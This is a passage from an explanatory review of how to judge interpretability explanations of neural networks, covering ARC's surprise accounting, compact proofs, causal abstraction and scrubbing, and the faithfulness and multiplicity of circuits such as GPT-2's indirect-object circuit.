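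Ayonrinde and colleagues don't think compression is enough for interpretability. They also require that people be able to understand each feature without tracking how it interacts with thousands of others. A short description of a model's internal activity isn't enough for the sampling test either, because it doesn't by itself provide an estimate of the model's average output.

### Surprise accounting

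ARC's version measures how surprising a network's behaviour remains once we have an explanation. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center gives the formula:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of bits of coincidence in it, or how many times something in it happened to work out. The remaining surprise is how unlikely the behaviour still is if the explanation is all we know. Both are measured in bits, so we can add them.

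A function of ten bits that always returns 1 has 1,024 possible inputs. It could have returned 0 or 1 on each, so without an explanation its behaviour has a surprise of 1,024 bits. Suppose we look inside and find a circuit with two halves, which read the same ten bits and feed their results into a final OR gate. An OR gate returns 1 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs. Specifying that the last gate is an OR and not an AND takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 1,024 × log₂(4/3), or about 425 bits, so the explanation and the remaining surprise now total about 426 bits.

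The two halves of the circuit are also mirror images. Wherever one has an AND gate the other has an OR gate, and the NOT gates, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, are placed so that the halves always return opposite results. One of the two results is therefore always 1, and so is the output. This fully explains the output, so the remaining surprise is zero. The explanation takes 1 bit for each of the 9 pairs of gates and 19 pairs of connections that have to match, plus the 1 bit for the final gate, for a total of 29 bits. In ARC's own example, a similar circuit with eight inputs, the total falls from 256 bits to 23.

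ARC suggests deciding when to stop looking by comparing the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. Suppose someone had found our circuit by generating random ones until one always returned 1. If this had taken about 500 million attempts, or about 29 bits of selection, we would have no reason to expect a better explanation. If it had taken only a thousand attempts, or 10 bits, we would probably have missed something.

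This makes the standard quite permissive about memorisation. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, and no explanation of its behaviour has lower total surprise than the list, the list is a good enough explanation. The method also requires judgement, because we have to decide what else could have happened at each step. This is easy for an AND gate that could have been an OR, but harder for weights that can take any value. ARC has applied the method to a trained network with only ten parameters.

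### Compact proofs

A proof offers another way to score an explanation, because its length can be measured. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each network has to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and the networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

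The researchers found that the networks work in a simple way. An attention mechanism gives each of the four numbers a weight, which is about 3.4 times as large as the weight for a number one smaller. The network then copies the number with the most weight. The researchers turned this account into 102 proof strategies. Each strategy consists of a calculation that produces a figure from the network's weights and an argument that the true accuracy can't be lower than that figure. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

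| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Proven accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Quadratic, most simplified | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than checking all 16.8 million inputs. It relies on a theorem that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences built from them. The sub-cubic proof also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of a number. The quadratic proof replaces more of the network with simple approximations, which loses accuracy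 without saving a noticeable number of operations. The researchers found no way to handle the copying step with much less computation, so that computation remains.

Gross and colleagues found that better understanding made shorter proofs possible, and that proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds on networks that matched the simplified description more closely. The second trend was moderate even for the strategy where it was clearest. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of how a network works, whatever method produced it. The evidence so far comes from very simple networks, with one attention layer and none of the MLP layers that make up much of a language model.

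The main obstacle is that small errors can accumulate. In these networks, a product of several matrices determines attention, and a single simple pattern describes the product almost perfectly. But when Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix with a simple pattern separately, they had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful. They suspect that in many networks such errors don't build up, but that there is no short explanation for why.

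ARC, which funded the work, concludes that proofs will not scale to large networks. It prefers to assume that errors are unrelated until someone shows otherwise. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, used this assumption to analyse the same kind of network. His estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs were, but it came without a guarantee.

Even the cubic proof fails the sampling test when judged purely as an estimate. By the paper's count of operations, it takes about as much computation as running the network on four inputs. Sampling four inputs would give a typical error of 1.4 percentage points, while the proven accuracy is 4.6 points too low. The proof provides certainty, which sampling never can, but certainty doesn't count in the sampling test.

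### From a short description to a good estimate

Compression could still help with the sampling test if it supplied the advice that the matching sampling principle requires. An appendix to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* outlines how this might work for networks general enough to run any program. The appendix defines a program as efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can rebuild it, in time proportional to its length, and then run it. The plan is to find an estimator that needs no advice and works on every program that is not efficiently compressible. For efficiently compressible programs, the advice would be the compressed version, and the estimator would work on that instead.

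This approach is attractive because it might reduce the worst case to the typical one. Random weights are almost never compressible, so a method that works on random weights might work on all incompressible ones. This relies on the assumption that any structure that misleads the estimator also gives us a shorter way to write the network down. In our ten-bit circuit, for example, if we treat the two halves as independent coin flips, we estimate an average output of 0.75 instead of 1. The mirror symmetry that causes this error also lets us store just one half with an instruction to build the other.

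This advice would also be easy to check, unlike the advice in ARC's general version, because the estimator can run the short program and compare its output with the network's weights.

Misleading structure provably implies some kind of compression. Suppose an estimator fails on only one in 2¹⁰⁰ possible networks. We could list all the failures and identify any one of them by its place in the list, which takes about 100 fewer bits than writing out its weights. But making the list would mean testing every possible network. ARC needs the stronger claim that there is always a compressed version we can unpack quickly, but has not proved it.

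Finding the compressed version may be harder still. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that most cryptographers believe we can scramble a program so well that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, they might have a short description that no one could recover. This is one reason ARC wants to build the advice during training. However, *Competing with sampling* says it is unclear whether the explaining algorithm could find the compression in the time available.

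### Short descriptions that are slow to use

AlphaZero is the clearest case of a short description that gives little practical understanding. DeepMind's game-playing system reached superhuman strength at chess without learning from human games. Its network has tens of millions of parameters, but the rules of chess take only a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is a short program. As Winer points out, the program and a random seed are in principle enough to determine everything about the network. AlphaZero therefore has very low Kolmogorov complexity.

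But to learn anything about the network from this description, we would first have to repeat the training, which takes thousands of hours on specialised chips. Sampling would give a good estimate of the network's average output over a set of positions long before the training finished. Perfect play has an even shorter description, which is to search every possible continuation to the end of the game, but this is completely impractical.

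The natural reply is to limit how long a description may take to use. Winer suggests that the right advice for AlphaZero might be a series of programs that starts with the short one, with each later program longer but faster to run. Presumably an estimator with little time would use a long, fast program, while one with more time could use a shorter one.

Finzi and colleagues develop a precise measure of this kind, called epiplexity. It is minimum description length with a time limit. From all the programs P that run within time T, we choose the one that minimises

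|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X, and E is the average over the data. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, or the structure that someone with that much time can use. The other term is whatever still looks random to them.

Winer proposes a series of time-limited sophistication measures. Finzi and colleagues show that the obvious way to put a time limit on sophistication makes it trivial for every string. So if ARC's advice takes this form, it will need a more careful definition, perhaps one like epiplexity.

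One of their experiments shows how the best description changes with the time available. They trained networks to predict a row of cells after 64 updates. Each update follows a simple rule, which sets every cell's new value by looking at that cell and the one on either side of it. With little computing power, the best networks predicted the final row directly, and their descriptions grew longer as computing power increased, probably because they were learning more patterns in how the cells behave. Above a certain threshold, a network that worked through intermediate steps did better, and the length of the best description dropped sharply. That network had probably learned the simple rule, which is useful only with enough computing power to apply it repeatedly. The researchers consider this unusual, and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in most natural data.

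ARC's definition of efficient compression already requires the short program to rebuild the weights in time proportional to their length. AlphaZero's training recipe is far too slow to qualify. The objection therefore refutes the simple view that the shortest description is always the best explanation, but not ARC's version.

AlphaZero is a difficult case for ARC. Its weights are clearly not random, but nobody knows whether they have a description that is both much shorter than the network and quick to unpack. If they don't, the estimator for incompressible networks would have to handle all their structure without any advice. Winer describes this part of the research as half-baked, because ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

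## Understanding as predicting the effects of interventions

A short description of a network can reproduce its outputs without letting us predict what would happen if we changed something inside it. This is a serious gap on Woodward's (1997) account, in which an explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. For example, we can predict a storm from a falling barometer reading, but the reading doesn't explain the storm, because holding up the needle wouldn't prevent it.

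Neural networks suit this standard unusually well because researchers can record or overwrite any number inside a network and repeat the experiment as often as they like. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that researchers have far better access to a network than to a brain, limited only by the computing power their tools need. We can therefore test an account of a network directly by using it to predict the output after a change to the internal activity, and then making the change.

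### Swapping values between inputs

The main method for doing this is causal abstraction. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z:

1. Propose a simple algorithm. Here, it adds x and y to get S, then adds z.
2. Map each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network. For example, S might correspond to the activity of a group of neurons, L.
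3. Make matching changes to the algorithm and the network, and compare their outputs.

The change in the third step is an interchange intervention, which uses a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, S is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. If we run the algorithm on the base but set S to 9, it returns 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. In the network, we record the activity of L on the source, then run the network on the base and overwrite L with the recording. If L holds x + y and the rest of the network uses it as the algorithm does, the network also returns 12.

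An output of 6 would suggest that L has no effect, and an output of 15 would suggest that L already holds the full sum. But a single swap may not distinguish between two hypotheses. If L held y + z, the network would return 1 + 11, which is also 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the output would be 12 under the original hypothesis and 13 if L held y + z. The 1,000 possible inputs give a million pairs of base and source, and the match is exact only if the outputs agree on all of them.

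Some swaps are also uninformative. The source (0, 3, 9) has the same x + y as the base, so the output should stay at 6, and a group of neurons with no role would pass the test. Swaps that should change the output are a much better test.

Large networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) defines this as the fraction of cases where the altered network's output matches the algorithm's.

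### Values that are present but unused

These tests can expose an explanation that fits every output but is wrong about the internal cause. An appendix to the 2021 paper describes an adding network with three internal units. Unit 1 holds x + y, unit 2 holds x + y + z, and unit 3 holds z. The output is copied from unit 2 and doesn't depend on units 1 and 3.

The two-step algorithm gives the right answer on every input to this network, and the network's activity contains both of the algorithm's intermediate values. Researchers often look for such values with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activity. A probe would read x + y perfectly from unit 1. But if we replace unit 1's value of 3 with 9, the output is still 6, so the network doesn't use unit 1 to add.

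Geiger and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network. The task was to decide how two sentences relate. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on the language model BERT got 88.5% of these right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3%. The algorithm they proposed compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results. Probes found one of these comparisons at nearly every location the researchers tried in BERT, but swaps showed that it affected the answer at only a few of them.

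To score the match, they took 1,000 examples and looked for the largest subset within which every swap agreed with the algorithm. For almost every step of the algorithm, this subset was substantial in BERT and much smaller in the LSTM. This is good evidence that the two networks work differently, but it falls well short of a full explanation of BERT, because they tested each step separately, used only examples the network had answered correctly, and accepted subsets in which as few as one swap ought to change the answer.

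A failed test can also be hard to interpret. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers have to choose which mappings to test, so they may miss a structure that is there.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes something that should matter and checks that the output changes as predicted. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a method that instead changes everything that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. Redwood drew on ARC's ideas about heuristic explanations.

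The hypothesis has to specify which parts of the network matter and what each one computes. Working backwards from the output, the procedure then replaces activity throughout the network:

- A part that matters gets its activity from a random input on which it should have the same value. On (1, 2, 3), the part that supposedly holds x + y could take its activity from (0, 3, 8).
- A part that doesn't matter gets its activity from any random input.

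Redwood uses activity from other inputs because the more common practice of setting a part to zero may put the network in a state it never normally reaches. Performance could then drop even if the part carried no relevant information.

In the three-unit network, anyone who believed the two-step algorithm would call unit 2 irrelevant. The procedure would then replace unit 2's value with the total from a random input. The output copies unit 2, so the answers would be useless.

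Redwood tested the method on a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of parentheses balances. It measured success by the loss, on a scale where the original network scores 100% and randomly shuffled labels score 0%. The hypothesis was that some parts of the network check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while another checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Two versions of the hypothesis, each with details of how the network does one of these checks, recovered 88% and 84% of its performance. A version with the details of both recovered only 72%, so some of the details were wrong or missing.

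The second test was on how a small language model continues repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text now ends in "A", the model tends to predict "B". Redwood's first account of this recovered 35% of the performance, and a revised one recovered 86%. However, the revisions let more information through the network, so the procedure had less to replace. A hypothesis that every detail matters would lead to no replacements and a perfect score. A high score is therefore impressive only when the hypothesis is specific, much as a close fit to data is impressive only when the description is short.

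False hypotheses can also pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one the network detects. A network may also have a part that suppresses a rule of thumb where the rule doesn't apply. On examples where the rule does apply, that part only hurts performance, so leaving it out of the hypothesis can raise the score.

Even so, the method was strict enough that its results disappointed its inventors. One of them, Buck Shlegeris, later wrote that these negative results led the team to abandon interpretability research within months. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy examples.

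### Mappings that fit any algorithm

A deeper problem with interchange interventions comes from the mapping between algorithm and network. In trained networks, a variable such as x + y is usually spread across many neurons that also carry other information, so swapping a group of neurons can't swap that variable alone. Researchers deal with this by applying an invertible function φ to the activity h to get new coordinates, z = φ(h). They swap some of these coordinates between inputs and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. In distributed alignment search, the standard version of this method, φ is a rotation that researchers train to make the effects of the swaps match the algorithm, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

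If φ can be any invertible function, it can create the structure it is supposed to find. In the three-unit network, suppose φ leaves units 1 and 3 unchanged and replaces unit 2 with unit 2 minus unit 1. We swap the first coordinate, then convert back by adding its new value to the second coordinate.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 (copied to output) | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 6 | 3 |
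| Source (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Base after a direct swap of unit 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Base after a swap through φ | 9 | 12 | 3 |

The output is now 12, as the two-step algorithm requires, and the same mapping works for every pair of inputs. But the network still ignores unit 1, while φ carries the value from unit 1 to unit 2 and does the addition. The altered activity doesn't look unusual, because the input (4, 5, 3) produces the same three values.

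Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. With no restriction on φ, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as all finite pieces of text do.
- Each layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Each layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
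- The network is large enough to have room for the algorithm's variables.

The proof works because the input can be recovered from the activity of any layer. The mapping can therefore, in effect, compute what the algorithm would return after a swap and produce activity that makes the network return the same thing.

The theorem only covers networks that solve the task, but the experiments include networks that can't. Sutter and colleagues used a second neural network as φ and measured agreement on swaps held out from its training. In their first task, a small MLP receives four lists of numbers and should answer yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The trained MLP is over 99% accurate. When φ was a rotation, agreement with the natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer uses the intermediate values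 there. When φ was a neural network, agreement was nearly perfect in every layer. It still exceeded 80% in an MLP with random weights.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, then picks the other. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with a flexible mapping, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% agreement on models of every size before any training. They could also align the algorithm with the two small trained models that fail the task, though less accurately.

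In the MLP task, one exception was an algorithm that copies the first list and then computes the answer. Agreement with it stayed around 50%, about what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues think their mapping network was too small, because the information seemed to be there. Even when a perfect mapping exists, it may not be possible to learn it, but in most of these experiments they learned one good enough to make the test uninformative.

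### Restricting the mapping

The simplest remedy is to restrict the mapping to rotations. No rotation can make the three-unit network pass on every pair of inputs. In the largest Pythia model, agreement under rotations roughly followed the model's own performance, as we would want from a useful test, and approached 100% only at the end of training. A flexible mapping scored nearly 100% throughout. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have been doing part of the task.

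Restricted mappings remain common in 2026. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses a low-dimensional linear mapping to find the steps of addition in a language model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which compares explanations of different networks, requires linear mappings that can't amplify activity in either direction. A limit like this would exclude the φ in our example.

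A recent negative result shows that a proposed explanation can fail the restricted test. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used rotations to look for a carry digit inside a language model doing four-digit arithmetic. On held-out problems, the swaps produced the correct altered answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The rates were also low on the problems used to select the swaps, at 3.1% and 9.4%. The model might still store a carry digit in a form that no rotation can isolate.

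That possibility is the main weakness of the remedy. Small recurrent networks can store sequences in clearly non-linear ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that had a non-linear representation and played a causal role, but researchers who mostly look for linear representations are unlikely to find non-linear ones. The restriction is reasonable if networks store information linearly, but the test can't establish that they do.

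Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest judging mappings by how well they generalise. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits, because the mapping lets us control the network as the algorithm requires. But they think a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new situations. They cite an experiment in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

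Sutter and colleagues' results give this reply some support. When they trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, agreement was low, although the same kind of mapping had succeeded on new examples that resembled the old ones. Generalisation is therefore a useful test only if the new cases differ from the old ones in the right way, and researchers have to decide which differences to test. Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that Sutter and colleagues' mapping network couldn't learn the required mappings, but this seems to be true only of the copying algorithm.

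*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree exactly under matching interventions, we may not know where the network represents each variable. To locate the variables, researchers need a further constraint that ties each one to its own part of the network.

### Scores from sampled inputs

The score is nearly always an average over sampled inputs, whatever mapping we allow. Geiger and colleagues drew 1,000 examples and tested all one million ordered pairs. Causal scrubbing draws random inputs, replaces activity at random and averages the results. Faithfulness scores for circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly produce a behaviour, are also usually computed from samples.

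Like any sample, these swaps can miss rare behaviour. For example, swaps between ordinary inputs might never activate the year check in Hilton's imagined model. The million pairs are also less informative than a million independent ones, because they reuse the same 1,000 examples.

Larger samples reduce the error, but we still have to assume something about how the network behaves on inputs we haven't tested. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows why with a simple construction. If an algorithm matches a network on inputs 1 to n, there can be another network that behaves identically on those inputs but no longer matches the algorithm once we add input n + 1.

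In a mechanistic estimate, we can't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones, so we can't rely on a high intervention score. Suppose that swaps on a sample of inputs support the two-step algorithm for adding three random digits. The algorithm implies an average output of 3 × 4.5 = 13.5, but using that figure for the network means assuming that the network matches the algorithm on the untested inputs too. We can avoid this assumption for the three-unit network by reading its weights. Unit 2 adds the three digits with a weight of 1 each and the output copies it, so we know the average is 13.5 without running the network.

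## Understanding as a faithful account of the computation

An explanation can sound right and still misdescribe how a network works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

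An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the model more when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgements of quality out of tests of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

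They also recommend measuring faithfulness by degree. An explanation simpler than the model loses some information, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and an all-or-nothing standard would reject nearly every explanation. For neural networks, researchers mostly measure faithfulness either by ablating everything an explanation leaves out and seeing how much of the behaviour remains, or by checking whether someone who has only a verbal description can predict what the network does.

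### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The paper studies how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence, meaning the person who receives something. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

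GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The circuit contains 26 of them. Some detect that John appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from John, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to stop the model from being overconfident. The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced each head's activity with its activity on a sentence with other names and checked which replacements mattered.

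They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for Mary minus its score for John. The full model averages 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. To ablate a head, they replaced its activity with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next.

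Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) the average when only the circuit is intact. C∖K is the circuit without some group of heads K. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every group K within the circuit. The largest gap they found was 3.09.
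- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there should be some K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every head made a difference of at least 1% of the model's performance.

A small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A alone reproduces every output, and so does B. Choosing the smallest faithful circuit leaves A and B tied and rules out the true account, which includes both. The completeness test reveals that a node is missing, because the network still works through B when A is removed, but removing A from the circuit that contains only A leaves nothing.

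GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. But the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Removing the same heads from both the circuit and the model left only small gaps between the two for random subsets and for whole categories of heads, but a deliberate search for bad cases found the gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's full logit difference.

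A cruder circuit without the backup heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, so it scored better than the full circuit on that criterion. Its incompleteness was easier to show, though the deliberate search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

The researchers also used the circuit to find a weakness in the model. Because the heads detect a repeated name, the researchers repeated the other name too, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the account is partly right, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

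### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The 87% depends on how the researchers did the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Ablating the connections between heads, instead of whole heads, raised the median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is a problem because the original hypothesis was about specific connections. Ablating at every position in the sentence, instead of only those the circuit specifies, lowered the scores. Scores also tended to fall when the replacement activity came from a single other sentence instead of an average.

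The scores also varied widely between sentences. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the score divides by the full model's preference, which was close to zero in those cases. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Different ablations can give different circuits for the same model. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting its value to zero breaks the program, so the connection belongs in the circuit under that ablation. It doesn't belong if the ablation replaces its value with the value from another input, because that changes nothing. Three automatic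 search methods that use values from other inputs perfectly recovered the circuit defined by replacement but not the one defined by zeroing. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. For example, researchers have to decide whether the indirect-object circuit should include the parts of GPT-2 that determine that a name comes next.

The choice of intervention can change what a researcher concludes about a real model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons that strongly affected a small language model's answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because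 their activity is nearly the same for every question. A researcher who ran only the first experiment might have concluded that these neurons recall capitals.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed test, many circuits can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave perfect answers on their own.

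They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "either input but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activity, for a total of 45,543. Most of these interpretations are incompatible because they differ in the steps or in where the steps happen in the network.

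The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Large models learn many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than these results suggest. However, in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few small layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

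Explanations that contradict each other about the computation can't all be faithful to it, though Méloux and colleagues accept that this may not matter to someone who only wants useful predictions.

One reply is that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in a sequence, varying how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. As a check, the researchers trained small networks to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. They conclude that the search picks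 somewhat arbitrarily among redundant connections, and suggest keeping only those that most repeated searches find.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the method of analysis and got a less reassuring result. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits were mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late ones. Their agreement on which sentences they got right was barely above chance, at 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

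Many of these circuits were bad explanations. A third had only 10 of the network's 32,491 connections, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%, no better than guessing between two names, so disagreement among them doesn't show that good explanations conflict. But agreement was almost as low among the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate. Circuits of the same size were still more consistent than random circuits in which layers they indicated were important, so the searches find something real.

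The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one search method and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also found that circuits depend heavily on the search method. Two methods found circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas one of those methods found circuits for two different tasks with an average overlap of 0.56. With that method, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task, but typically only 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples.

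Redundancy explains some of this. In a second experiment, Yavuz changed language models' answers to two-step questions by replacing the activity of 12 neurons, for example turning "Scar" into "Simba" in a question about *The Lion King*. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer, so any claim to have found "the" neurons responsible would be wrong.

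### Standard benchmarks

Researchers can at least agree on how to score circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that fixes the tasks and the inputs that supply replacement activity. It defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the full network scores 1. The benchmark computes f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, so that no one can choose a flattering size.

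It then summarises the results with two scores. One rewards circuits for performing the task well, and the other measures how far their performance is from the full model's, whether better or worse. The choice of score matters for parts like the two heads in GPT-2 that push against the right answer, because leaving them out improves performance but makes the account less accurate.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the best method's circuits closely matched the full model, with an average distance of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. But the benchmark also includes a network that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. On that network, the same method ranked a real connection above a spurious one only 28% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the best method there did so 81% of the time. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the first method may have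 done worse because it used fewer examples, and the two networks differ. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a good faithfulness score as proof that the circuit is right.

Later work addresses some remaining problems. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining search methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked well on the benchmark. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes stability guarantees, because swapping the examples for equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a score for how much damage removing the circuit does, since other components may compensate for its loss. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a similar test. In the example with nodes A and B, removing A does no damage, so A can't be the whole explanation.

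Loose scoring can overstate a circuit's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the common practice of keeping every outgoing connection from a circuit's components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search had selected.

### Predicting from a description

Researchers who have found a circuit still need to work out what its parts do. They usually describe this in words, and they can test a description by how well it supports predictions, a property called simulatability. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version of this test that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017, in which people see an input and an explanation but not the model, and have to predict the model's output.

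Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the idea at OpenAI. As The Decoder explains in *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, the method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees passages of text with a neuron's activity marked, and writes a description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 uses the description to predict the neuron's activity.
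3. The researchers score the description by how closely the predictions match the real activity.

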